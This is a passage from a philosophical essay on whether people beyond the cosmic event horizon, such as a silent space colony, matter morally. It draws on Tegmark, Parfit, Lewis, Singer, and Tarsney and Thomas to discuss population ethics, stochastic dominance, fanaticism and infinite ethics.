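To get the last figure, Tegmark calculates that a region the size of the observable universe has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons at temperatures below 100 million degrees. Each place is either filled or empty, which gives 2^(10¹¹⁵) arrangements, or very roughly 10^(10¹¹⁵). We would expect to search about that many regions before finding a match. The distance grows as the cube root of the number of regions, but this makes almost no difference for numbers this large. Tegmark thinks your nearest copy is probably much closer than the table suggests, because planet formation and evolution make people more likely than randomly arranging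 matter would. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) repeats the same three estimates.

Astronomers have good evidence that matter is evenly spread as far as they can see, but nobody has observed that space is infinite. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* notes that cosmologists commonly believe it is, but calls that belief speculative. If the bold version of horizon complementarity is right, there would not be infinitely many separate regions in which copies could occur.

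Unlimited time might have the same effect as unlimited space. Pittard writes in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that some leading cosmological models predict vast numbers of brains forming by chance in otherwise empty space in the far future, including physical duplicates of your own.

If Tegmark's assumptions hold, Ines's program already runs somewhere, and so does the program of every other possible settler, so launching the ship leaves α unchanged. The people at home who would be 10 worse off also have counterparts elsewhere with and without that loss, so the loss doesn't count against the launch either. This is true even though exact copies of the officials at home would all make the same decision, because slightly different officials elsewhere will decide otherwise, and chance will assemble some colonies that nobody launched.

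Bostrom argues against counting identical experiences only once, because in an infinite universe it would mean that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure. It would also undermine science. The cosmic microwave background has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1 degrees. We trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one, and this reason disappears if identical experiences count only once.

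Physicalists have a partial answer. An agent's choices make no difference if everything happens anyway, so the agent can base its decisions on the possibility that the universe is smaller. In the original launch example, launching was better than doing nothing by 54. If p is the probability that every computation already runs, the difference becomes

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 54 = 54(1 − p)

This is positive unless p is exactly 1, so the agent still launches. But an agent that is 99% sure of an infinite universe acts only because of the 1% chance that it is wrong. If it became certain, it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

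### Counting by amount or by region

One could instead weight each computation by how often it runs, as Bostrom's view suggests. The second software colony would then be worth as much as the first. However, α doesn't contain the number of runs, so the loss function would need another input. We would have to count copies in each new theory of physics, which would bring back some of the translation that this approach was meant to avoid. In an infinite universe, there are infinitely many copies of Ines with or without the launch, so we would also need a way to compare infinite totals.

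Another option is to count only what runs in a particular region, such as the affectable universe. The launch then clearly matters, because the nearest copies of the colony are almost certainly far outside it. But the value of a computation would then depend on where it runs. The settlers' affectable universe is different from ours, so they and the people at home would disagree about which lives count. We would also have to ignore everybody in a galaxy 30 billion light years away because we can't reach them.

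A compromise is to let each extra copy add less value than the one before. In a discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, one participant separates two questions: whether two identical brains have one experience or two, and whether two identical experiences are twice as valuable as one. Someone could accept Bostrom's answer to the first and still say no to the second. Suppose the first copy of the colony is worth 100, the second 50, the third 25 and so on. The total can never exceed 200, and infinitely many copies have already brought it there, so the launch would again add nothing.

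*Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* recommends celebrating the possibility of an endlessly repeating cosmos. It argues that we can reasonably have preferences about the overall size and structure of the universe. In the original theory, though, a function of (y, α) cannot express a preference for repetition itself, because α is the same whether a program runs once or forever.

### Simulated forests

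Some of what people value may not be a computation. Kosoy accepts that, on this theory, a thing and a simulation of it are equally valuable. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates a classical universe, and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the theory's loss function couldn't really distinguish them.

A simulated Ines may be an acceptable substitute for one made of flesh. If minds are computations, both have the same experiences, so someone who wants Ines to have a good life gets what they wanted. But anyone who rejects that view of minds has no reason to accept the substitute.

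The view that value attaches to computations wherever they run is harder to accept for the ship that carries only seeds and spores. On this view, the forest they grow into has value because it carries out the same computation as a program that simulates a forest in enough physical detail. A large enough computer on Earth could run that program too. If the computer were cheaper than the ship, the view implies that people at home should buy the computer and leave the distant planet bare.

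They would also have to choose which theory of physics the program simulates. Kosoy and Appel discuss an agent that wants diamonds, which could be defined by their chemistry or by their quantum structure. The two definitions may pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in others, and they regard the choice as a matter of definition. Kosoy and Appel leave open what to do when the chosen theory involves chance.

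Kosoy told Filan that people might object to treating things and their simulations as equivalent, or might find it liberating because it removes the worry that we are in a simulation. The equivalence offers little to someone who paid to have a real plaque carried out of the solar system on a spacecraft, because a perfect simulation of the plaque leaving would satisfy the theory even if the real one were never launched.

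## Whether loss of contact changes moral weight

Even if people at home can coherently want a silent colony to thrive, they might think its silence makes the settlers matter less. Let w be the weight they give a settler relative to someone they can still hear from. Discounting by w affects the earlier examples exactly as doubt about the settlers' existence did, so people at home should still launch if w is above about 0.16, and still pay for the sturdy ship if w is above 1/80. A moderate discount changes neither decision, but one that brings w close to zero changes both.

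Giving people less moral weight once they cross the horizon is hard to defend. Settlers leaving Earth would notice nothing as they passed it, 8.2 billion light years away, yet a child born the day after the crossing would count for less than a sibling born the day before. The settlers could discount everyone on Earth for the same reason. A government could also reduce its obligations to emigrants by sending them nine billion light years away instead of eight. A better argument for giving the settlers less weight would appeal to something that contact makes possible, such as friendship, cooperation or a shared government.

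### Impartial views

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than anyone else's. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, restates this principle in terms of desires: each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil everyone's desires. Neither version makes a person's weight depend on where they are or whether they can reply, so both give people beyond the horizon full moral weight (w = 1).

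Peter Singer reached a similar conclusion about famine relief in 1972. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, whether the person in danger is a child in a nearby pond or a stranger on another continent. Singer allowed that we may know better how to help people near us. But that affects how much good our help does, and the engineers have already included it in their odds for the ship. Reducing w as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

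On these views, the settlers never lose any moral weight, but the duty to help them ends once nobody at home can help, which happens early in the voyage. The destination galaxy goes out of Earth's reach about 5 billion years from now, and light can cover only 4.5 billion comoving light years before then. A distress call can get home in time for a useful answer only if the ship sends it during the first 2.25 billion light years of the voyage. People at home can still receive reports sent during the next 6 billion light years, but no reply will catch up with the ship unless it stops short of its destination. Someone who learns from one of these reports that the reactor is failing has no duty to fix it, since they can't, but the failure is just as bad as it would be nearby.

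### Duties that depend on a relationship

Many people think they owe more to their own children, patients or fellow citizens than to strangers. Some of these relationships can end. Parfit points out that a doctor has special obligations to current patients but not to former patients who now have another doctor. A parent's relation to a child cannot end, because the child cannot exist without being that parent's child.

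A woman on Earth whose daughter joins the crew is therefore still her mother after the last report. She may be unable to do anything more for her daughter, but the horizon gives her no reason to care less. The crew's doctor on Earth does eventually stop being their doctor. But the patients in Parfit's example have moved to another doctor, while the crew will have another only if the people who launch the ship send one. Those people have to hand the duty on, and can't treat it as over just because the ship is far away.

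On some views, what people owe each other depends on whether they share institutions. John Rawls meant his principles for distributing wealth to apply within a single society, whose members live under the same laws and economic system. Between societies, he proposed a weaker duty to help those that lack the means to govern themselves decently. On a view like this, people at home don't have to keep distant settlers as rich as themselves once the two groups stop sharing institutions.

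A ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would stop sharing institutions with Earth almost at once. It would stay ahead of anything sent after it for a very long time, so no court or parliament on Earth could govern its crew. When the ship crosses the horizon billions of years later, there are no shared institutions left to lose. The weaker duty to help a struggling society survives the launch, but people at home can fulfil it almost entirely through what they put on board.

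Some duties to the settlers can be carried out on Earth and don't depend on contact. If people at home promised to support the settlers' elderly relatives, they still have to do so when the settlers can never find out whether they did.

### Two strangers

Someone might object that the colony's fate can't matter to people at home because it can't make their own lives better or worse. Parfit discusses desires about outcomes like this using two examples of strangers, which are easy to confuse.

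Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that the desire will soon fade. He wants her to succeed even if she does so after he has stopped caring about it. People on Earth can likewise want a colony beyond the event horizon to thrive even after everyone on Earth has forgotten it.

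The second stranger has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit wants this stranger to recover, and the stranger does so much later, after Parfit has forgotten their meeting. On the unrestricted desire theory of welfare, anything that fulfils one of a person's desires is good for that person, so the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory. *Hidden Desires* (2022), which defends desire theories, calls desires like this one "remote" and includes them in its list of objections to such theories.

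This objection concerns only whether the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. It is obviously good for the stranger, and Parfit had reason to want it for the stranger's sake. The Success Theory avoids the objection by counting only desires about one's own life, but this changes only our view of what benefits the person who has the desire. The stranger's recovery is still a good thing. To get from "the colony can't benefit me" to "I have no reason to care about it", we would also have to assume that people have reason to care only about their own welfare, which Parfit spends much of the book arguing against.

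On the Success Theory, what happens to a distant colony can still affect the welfare of somebody at home. Parfit imagines an exile who will never hear from their children again. If an avalanche kills one of the children, this is terrible for the child but doesn't make the exile's life go worse. If the children's lives go wrong because of the exile's mistakes as a parent, the exile's life does go worse, because being a good parent was one of the exile's aims.

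An engineer who wanted above all to build a sound ship is in the same position. If a failed weld kills the colony, the engineer's life has gone worse, although nobody on Earth will ever know. If an asteroid destroys the colony instead, the engineer has not failed in the same way, but the outcome is just as bad for the settlers.

The theory also applies in the other direction. In another of Parfit's examples, someone works for fifty years to save Venice, and a flood destroys the city after that person's death. On the Success Theory, this person's life went less well than we had thought, because the work was in vain. Suppose that the person had instead joined the crew and was alive in the colony when people on Earth let Venice flood. More strangely, their neglect would make the settler's life go worse, even though nothing they did could affect the colony. Parfit thinks that we could defensibly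 accept or deny the claim about the dead campaigner. If we accept it, we can make people's lives better or worse even outside the affectable universe, though we can change people's experiences only within it.

### Other worlds and distant parts of this one

David Lewis's **modal realism** involves a more extreme separation. Lewis believed that there is a real world for every way things could have been, and that none of these worlds affects another. If a child drowns here whom you could have saved, then in another world your "counterpart", Lewis's term for somebody very like you, saves a child very like this one.

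Robert Adams objected in 1974 that modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are equally real, seems to make evil unimportant. If an evil will occur in some other world anyway, there seems to be no reason to prevent it in ours, since our choices can't change the total amount of good and evil across all the worlds.

*Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell, 2005) examines Lewis's reply. Lewis agreed that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be better, because that system could not have been different. But people want things for themselves and for their own world. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win, and wants to be that person. Lewis held that the evils in other worlds are not ours to prevent. He thought modal realism was a problem only for an unusually pure utilitarian, who wants to maximise total good wherever it occurs.

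Cresswell thinks this works for self-interest but is an odd thing to say about morality. Some people also say about poverty abroad that we are responsible only for our own, and others reject that view. Cresswell prefers an answer without favouritism. Roughly, you ought to do something if one of the worlds open to you in which you do it is better than any in which you don't. This rule compares worlds and never adds them up, so it doesn't matter that their total is fixed. Besides, for a modal realist, saying that your counterpart saves the child just means that you could have saved the child. If you couldn't have, nobody could blame you for failing.

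Even if Lewis may care specially about our own world, his definition doesn't allow people at home to treat the far side of the horizon as another world. The Oberlin College page *Modal Realism* explains that anything at any distance from us in space or time is part of our world. The event horizon is a distance, so whatever lies beyond it is part of our world too, including the colony at 12 billion light years and any people in a galaxy 100 billion light years away. Adams's objection doesn't apply to the colony either, because the amount of good in our world is not fixed in advance and depends partly on whether the ship leaves.

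Lewis's definition can't explain why people in our world should matter more. Matthew McGrath, whom Cresswell quotes, asks why cats with no spatial relation to ours wouldn't still be part of actuality. If such cats existed and could suffer, it is hard to see why the missing relation should make their suffering less bad. But someone who rejects the definition for this reason extends moral concern even further than Lewis did, and so has no reason to exclude the settlers.

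Cresswell also describes a case by Mark Heller, who defends Adams's objection, in which distant people do seem to matter to a choice here. Only Roz can save a child drowning on Earth, and only Lisa can save a child drowning on a distant planet settled by people from Earth. The women's choices depend on two linked electrons in their brains, which must always spin in opposite directions, so exactly one of the women will save the child in front of her. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear obligation to act. The story doesn't require the two planets to be in contact, so it would be the same if a horizon separated them.

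Cresswell accepts that such a link would be a fact about the world, even if it involved a disconnected part of it, and so could affect what Roz ought to do. Cresswell also accepts that Adams's objection would succeed if Lewis's other worlds were remote parts of the actual one. The copies in the infinite universe of the previous section are remote parts of the actual world, at some distance from us, so Lewis could not dismiss them as belonging to other worlds. He could still say that some evils are ours to prevent because we are the ones in a position to prevent them. People at home can say the same about the ship they are building, however many similar ships there are elsewhere.

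### Experiments on distance

Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, found that distance by itself did not affect how obliged people thought someone was to help. Examples of nearby and faraway victims usually differ in other ways, because we tend to learn about a nearby victim more directly, to belong to the same group, and to be better able to help. Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that separated distance from these factors. If most people had thought that distance alone weakened an obligation, the impartial view would at least have had to explain why they were wrong.

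They supported this finding with both conventional and Bayesian statistics. A conventional test may find no significant difference simply because there were too few participants, whereas a Bayesian analysis can measure how far the data favour there being no effect. They also discuss whether it matters if each participant judges both a near and a far case or only one. People who see both may notice that only the distance has changed and decide that it shouldn't count.

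In *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, a follow-up with both kinds of comparison, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) looked at the location of the means of helping. Under some conditions, people saw a stronger obligation when the means were close to the victim, although the distance between helper and victim had seemed irrelevant before. Before the launch, the ship's builders have their tools right next to the seats where the crew will sit, so they could accept that this kind of nearness matters and still owe the crew a sound ship.

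Another study, described on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, starts from Singer's argument and sets out to examine spatial distance, social distance and personal cost. One can easily be large while the others are small. The settlers will be farther away than any famine victim, but some of them are the launchers' friends, and the sturdy ship costs only 1 more than the cheap one.

Experiments like these provide only indirect evidence about permanent separation. The horizon ends both information and the ability to help, which are among the factors that Nagel and Waldmann separated from distance. To test whether people discount for silence, an experiment could describe two ships with the same price and chance of success, only one of which will ever report its arrival. Participants who would pay less for the silent ship's life support would be discounting for the silence. This result would describe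 people's judgments without showing that they are right.

### What the launchers owe

The people who approve the ship put the settlers where they are, unlike strangers who hear about a distant emergency. Someone who denies that we have strong duties to help distant people can still hold that we must not carelessly expose anyone to serious danger. That duty applies equally to failures before and after the last report. Similarly, a careless bridge builder is responsible for the bridge's collapse even if it happens after the builder's death.

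The launchers can keep meeting this responsibility after the ship has left, even without hearing from it. They could run an identical reactor on Earth and broadcast a warning if it developed a fault. But space will be nearly four times its present size when the ship lands, and delays will be stretched by the same factor. If the ship flies so fast that light barely gains on it, a warning sent a century after the launch will reach the colony nearly four centuries after the landing, so the ship will have to carry whatever the first few generations need.

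Adult volunteers can consent to such a voyage if the launchers tell them the real odds. They can also change their minds for part of the way, since a ship that turns round before 8.2 billion light years could in principle get home. However, Ord expects journeys between groups of galaxies to be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. If the ship carried frozen embryos instead, nobody on board could consent at launch.

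No child consents to being born, in the colony or anywhere else. A harder problem is that the colony's children may have no complaint about a bad ship. Suppose the sturdy ship and the cheap ship carry different embryos, and people from the cheap one will always be short of water but will have lives worth living. They can't say the launchers should have chosen the sturdy ship for their sake, because then they would never have existed. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. His answer is that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. On this principle, the launchers should choose the sturdy ship even though the cheap one would be worse for nobody. The principle doesn't depend on contact, and it applies equally to future generations on Earth.

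Permanent separation does affect the children in one way, by making a cruel society harder to escape. Someone born into such a society on Earth may be able to emigrate or attract help from abroad. Settlers can move to another colony if there is one nearby, but nobody at home can help them.

### Settlements that nobody can correct

Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift so far over billions of years that it no longer pursues its original aims, and that we might then say it had been replaced rather than survived. He doesn't assume this would be for the worse. The founders' values may be the mistaken ones, and contact could spread their mistakes to a colony just as easily as it could correct the colony's own.

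While settlements can still reach one another, a war or a destructive ideology can spread between them. Ord notes that isolation would end this danger and could allow each settlement much more freedom. Suppose ten settlements each have a 30% chance of becoming cruel. If they are so closely connected that all ten go the same way, there is a 30% chance that all become cruel. If they are isolated and develop independently, that chance falls to about 6 in a million, but the chance that at least one becomes cruel rises to 97%. The expected number of cruel settlements is three in both cases. Isolation therefore looks better to someone who mainly fears losing everything, and worse to someone who thinks we must not create even one place of permanent misery.

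The settlers might also reach galaxies that are already inhabited, and the launchers would then have exposed the inhabitants to neighbours whom nobody on Earth could restrain. Supporters of settlement can reply that the settlers might also rescue or protect others, but the launchers would have to justify imposing this risk on people who had no say in it.

Setting outposts off in a good direction, the task Ord describes, is easiest while they can still receive advice. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on seeding galaxy clusters suggests leaving seeds dormant until after isolation. Young settlements then couldn't fight one another, but no neighbour could help them either. Their designers would have to get the settlers' education, laws and values right in advance, without seeing how they worked out.

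It may be worth waiting to found distant colonies until we know more about how they would turn out. Suppose a good colony is worth 100 and a cruel one −200. With a 0.3 chance of cruelty, the expected value of a colony is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. If a million years of research lowered the chance to 0.29, the expected value would rise by 30%, to 13. According to Ord, the delay would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

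But a civilisation that waits might die out before it launches anything. Under these assumptions, the million-year wait is worthwhile only if the annual risk of extinction is below about one in four million. Ord thinks that independent settlements would make a civilisation much more robust to disasters, which is a reason to launch some sooner. The first ones could go to destinations well inside the return distance, so that people at home would eventually learn which designs and founding laws worked, and could wait for those results before sending anyone beyond it.

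## How populations beyond reach can affect present choices

A launch can create, help or harm the settlers, but nobody on Earth can do anything for the inhabitants of a galaxy 30 billion light years away, if it has any. They belong to the **background population**, which consists of all the beings whose existence and welfare a given choice cannot change. Suppose their welfare adds up to a finite total, K. In the original launch example, the expected total for the whole universe is K + 54 if the ship leaves and K if it stays in dock. The difference is

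(K + 54) − K = 54

whatever K is. Someone who wants the largest expected total can therefore ignore the background population, even while believing that its members matter as much as anyone else.

K cancels even if nobody knows what it is, provided it has an expected value. Some probability distributions are so spread out that they have none. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for humanity's own future, and the same might be true of K. The expected total would then be undefined with or without the launch. But the launch would still add 54 on average to whatever K turned out to be, so we could compare our options by the differences they make instead of their totals.

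The background population no longer cancels out of comparisons between our options if we care about something other than the sum of welfare, if we are cautious about risk, if the sum is infinite, or if our choice is evidence about what distant people do.

### Averages and the ancient Egyptians

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. If N people have average welfare b, and we add n people with welfare w, the average changes by

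(Nb + nw) / (N + n) − b = n(w − b) / (N + n)

The colony raises average welfare if its settlers' welfare, w, is above the average for everyone else, b, and lowers it if w is below b. Suppose the colony would have a million settlers with welfare 3, and that 100 billion other people exist. If the others average 5, the colony lowers the overall average by about 0.00002. If they average 1, it raises the overall average by the same amount. The settlers' lives are identical in both cases, but average utilitarians should cancel the launch in the first and approve it in the second. If b were −5, they should even welcome a colony of people at −3, whose lives are worse than nothing.

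To know whether having a child makes the world better, an average utilitarian has to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. This seems absurd, because nothing we do now can affect them. McMahan (1981) first raised this **Egyptology objection** in *Problems of Population Theory*, and Parfit gave it its usual form in *Reasons and Persons*. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a paper on a related view, points out that the simplest way to escape every objection of this kind is full separability, which lets us compare two outcomes without considering anyone who is the same in both. Adding up welfare is separable in this sense, but averaging it is not.

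Distant galaxies are a worse problem for the average view than Egypt. Archaeologists can at least dig up evidence about how Egyptians lived.

### Large backgrounds make averages behave like sums

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when the background population is large, the average view ranks our options as **critical-level utilitarianism** does. Under critical-level utilitarianism, adding a person improves the world only if their welfare is above a fixed level, which here is the average welfare of the background, b. In the formula above, the denominator N + n hardly depends on n if N is enormous, so the ranking follows the numerator, n(w − b). This is the sum, over the people we add, of the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds b.

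One of Tarsney and Thomas's examples starts with 10 billion people at welfare 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them at 1 and create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option is better on the average view, however many new people the second would create. With 100 billion new people, the averages are 2 and about 1.45. But if there is also a background population with an average welfare of 0, their formula implies that creating those 100 billion people becomes better once the background exceeds about 4.3 billion. That is fewer people than are alive today, and a small fraction of the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived.

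The real background is probably much larger. Tarsney and Thomas start with at least 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time and assume that a tenth die each year, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Regions beyond reach could add far more, because the whole universe seems to be at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, we should expect over 99% of it to be out of reach.

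These numbers matter most for decisions about humanity's survival. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ people are alive now with average welfare 1, and that 10¹⁷ people with average welfare 2 will live later unless a catastrophe prevents it. The chance of catastrophe is one half, and the background has an average welfare of 0. They calculate how much present welfare it would be worth giving up for a small reduction in the risk. For a reduction of one in a billion, their results come to:

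| Size of the background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up, on the average view |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ (past mammals, weighted by lifespan and brain cells) | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ (past vertebrates, or 1,000 civilisations as large as our own could become) | 2% |

Critical-level utilitarians would give up 2% in every row. When the background population is large enough, average utilitarians therefore care about the size of the future almost exactly as much as people who add up welfare do.

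Distant strangers also affect the verdicts of views that penalise inequality. On one such view, the value of an outcome is total welfare minus a penalty based on the average gap between pairs of people. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large background population, this becomes a sum in which some people's gains count for more than others'. Suppose everyone in the background has welfare 5 and the inequality weight is one quarter. Raising a settler from 1 to 2 is then worth 1.5, because it brings the settler closer to the distant majority, whereas raising one from 6 to 7 is worth 0.5, because it takes the settler further away.

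Some views have less plausible implications. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the worst-off person's welfare the most weight and reduces the weight by a constant factor at each higher rank. Suppose the factor is one half and ten people have welfare 100. Adding someone at 99.9 makes the world worse, because the other ten each move up a rank and their welfare counts for less. Tarsney and Thomas derive a stronger result of this kind, in which no number of even better lives can make up for adding one excellent life, and comment that it "seems crazy to us".

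### What anyone could know about the average

People at home need to know b to apply the average view to the launch, but they can't measure it. Tarsney and Thomas offer two guesses. If the background consists mostly of small animals that die young, b is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it consists mostly of advanced civilisations, b could be almost anything. Earth's fossils and living animals give some support to the first guess for Earth, but that guess is much less certain for other galaxies, since Earth is the only inhabited planet we know of.

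An average utilitarian could avoid the problem by counting only those within our causal future, which Bostrom calls a causal domain restriction. This changes how average utilitarians rank outcomes, though not how people who add up welfare do, since for them it only removes K from both sides of the comparison. Tarsney and Thomas object that, for an average utilitarian who adopts the restriction, an act would count as an improvement if it made our region better while making the world worse.

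Averaging only over future lives can also set people with the same values against each other. In an example credited to Wlodek Rabinowicz, two officials decide at different times, and each averages only over the lives that still lie ahead when they decide.

1. The first official must create either a person at 0, who will die before the second official decides, or a person at −1, who will live afterwards.
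2. The second official then adds either three people at 5 or one person at 6.
3. If the person at 0 has come and gone, the second official prefers one person at 6. If the person at −1 is there, the second official prefers three people at 5, since the averages are 3.5 and 2.5.
4. The first official foresees this, compares overall averages of 3 and 3.5, and creates the person at −1.

Both officials would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5. The same thing could happen between Earth and the colony, whose affectable regions overlap less and less.

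Tarsney and Thomas imagine a way to exploit average utilitarians. Total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy could create vast numbers of creatures with bland, nearly worthless lives and send us the evidence. If we were average utilitarians, this large background population, with average welfare near zero, would lead us to start behaving like total utilitarians. Nobody beyond the event horizon can do this to us, because they can't send us the evidence.

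### Taking risks in an uncertain universe

The 54 in the launch example is an average over two outcomes. With the cost of 10 included, the launch has a 0.7 chance of adding 90 to the world and a 0.3 chance of taking away 30. A cautious official might refuse that gamble. Ordinary decision theory allows this, because an official who always prefers more welfare to less can still give extra weight to losses.

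Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can rule out such caution. He relies on a principle that almost every decision theorist accepts, which is that nobody should choose a **stochastically dominated** option. One option dominates another in this sense if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every possible level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

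On its own, the launch doesn't dominate staying at home, because staying gives a better chance of avoiding a loss. But suppose the official cares about the total for the whole universe and is unsure of K. Pick any target for that total. The launch can make the difference between missing the target and reaching it in one way, and between reaching it and missing it in another:

- K falls short of the target by up to 90, and the launch succeeds.
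- K exceeds the target by less than 30, and the launch fails.

If K is so uncertain that every value in this range is about equally likely, the first case is about seven times as likely as the second (0.7 × 90 against 0.3 × 30). The launch then makes the universe more likely to reach the target. If this holds for every target, the launch stochastically dominates staying at home, and even the most cautious official has to approve it.

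By a theorem of Tarsney's, K is spread out enough here if no value is more than about seven times as likely as any other within 120 units of it. If K has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially, this is true when the middle half of the distribution is at least about 86 units wide. Uncertainty about the welfare of the entire universe must be vastly greater than that.

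However, Tarsney requires the probabilities of extreme values to fall off no faster than exponentially, and thinks our ignorance about the size of the universe guarantees this. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on its volume. One prior they have proposed for a finite universe makes the probability of a volume V proportional to V^(−5/3), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential. Anyone who gives some credence to a slowly shrinking distribution will also have an overall distribution that shrinks slowly, because the slow one outweighs the faster ones at large enough volumes.

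This argument requires much less of people at home than the average view does. They can apply it without knowing how well distant beings live. Their ignorance must be great enough, which they can establish from their own evidence, and K must be independent of both their choice and its result.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The argument becomes weaker as gambles become more extreme. In Tarsney's example, the official's uncertainty about the background value follows a Laplace distribution, with a 95% chance that the value lies within 500 lives of the midpoint. A gamble has a 0.5 chance of losing one life and a chance p of saving two. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing when p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523. If success would instead save 2,000 lives, the expected-value threshold falls to 0.00025, but the dominance threshold falls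 only to about 0.003, twelve times as high.

In general, a gamble on a very improbable payoff can dominate a sure benefit only if the payoff's probability is above roughly one divided by the width of the background uncertainty. Tarsney suggests a width of at least a billion lives. People would then have to take some gambles with about a one-in-a-billion chance of success, but could turn down a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² lives.

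In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to reach a different conclusion. **Fanaticism** is the claim that for any sure benefit and any probability, however small, there is a prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than having the sure benefit. Wilkinson argues for it roughly as follows.

1. Take a sure benefit and a tiny chance of a much larger one, where the tiny chance has the higher expected value.
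2. Imagine that the value of some remote events, in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy, is extremely uncertain and has nothing to do with this choice. With enough uncertainty, the tiny chance stochastically dominates the sure benefit.
3. Remote and unrelated events shouldn't affect how we rank our options.
4. So the tiny chance must be better even without that uncertainty.

Tarsney and Wilkinson disagree about the third step. Tarsney accepts that the right choice can depend on how uncertain we are about distant places, and uses this to distinguish reasonable gambles from absurd ones. Wilkinson finds such dependence as implausible as average utilitarianism's implication that welfare in ancient Egypt can affect what we should do now. His earlier paper, *In defence of fanaticism*, lists this dependence among the problems with rejecting fanaticism.

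Jeffrey Russell objected in 2023 that the third step leads to a contradiction if it covers every remote event. His argument uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Let H be a ticket that lets you play if a coin lands heads, and T one that lets you play if it lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Suppose a distant region also receives whatever H pays. If you choose H, you and the region both receive the payout on heads and nothing on tails, so the total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If you choose T, the region receives the payout on heads and you receive it on tails, so the total is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. T is now strictly better, so the distant region has changed the ranking.

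Wilkinson replies that the distant region in this example is not independent of the choice, because the same coin decides both. The argument for fanaticism needs the third step only for events that are probabilistically independent of our options, and this weaker principle avoids Russell's contradiction. But it is hard to justify the weaker principle without also justifying the stronger one. Wilkinson considers appealing to our dislike of doubling down on a single bet, but rejects this because the weaker principle and stochastic dominance together rule out nearly all such caution. A more promising defence is that, whatever the independent region turns out to contain, we face the same two options with a constant added to both.

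*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between the two. It argues that a general refusal to be fanatical conflicts with some very plausible principles, but that this doesn't oblige anyone to be a fanatic. We may have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure benefits.

### Caring only about one's own difference

An official could try to keep K out of the decision by caring about the difference the launch makes rather than how good the world is. Both attitudes lead to the same choices for someone who maximises expected value. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that they can lead to different choices for someone who is cautious about risk. Someone who is cautious about the difference they make will sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

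Suppose K is either 0 or 10, with equal probability, depending on an unknown fact of physics. A new reactor's effect depends on the same fact, so it will add 11 if K is 0 and subtract 9 if K is 10. The total will be 0 or 10 without the reactor, and 11 or 1 with it. The reactor clearly offers a better prospect for the world, but a cautious difference-maker may well refuse it because it has an even chance of adding 11 or subtracting 9.

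Greaves and colleagues also find that such people can collectively defeat their own purpose. If 1,000 officials each avoid a risk of doing harm by turning down an independent launch with a 0.7 chance of adding 90 and a 0.3 chance of losing 30, together they give up an almost certain gain of around 54,000.

### When the total is infinite

If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, K is infinite, and adding 54 doesn't change it. If it also contains infinitely many miserable people, the total is undefined because it depends on the order in which we count them. If each happy person counts as +1 and each miserable person as −1, the running total stays near 0 when we alternate between them, but grows forever when we count two happy people for each miserable one, which we can keep doing because neither group runs out.

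Average welfare can also be undefined in an infinite population, because it can depend on the order in which we count people. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 5 and infinitely many have welfare 1. If we count two people from the first group for every one from the second, the average approaches 3.67, and settlers with welfare 3 lower it. If we reverse the ratio, the average approaches 2.33, and the settlers raise it. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background population might make the average view agree exactly with critical-level utilitarianism, but they note that someone would first have to define the background's average welfare.

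If every act leaves the total unchanged, people who judge acts by the total have no reason to do anything. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) calls this problem "infinitarian paralysis" and considers several responses. One is to use hyperreal numbers, a system in which an infinite number plus 54 is larger than the infinite number alone. But the value of an infinite sum then depends on the order in which we list the places, and on a technical choice that nothing in ethics seems to determine. Another response is the causal domain restriction.

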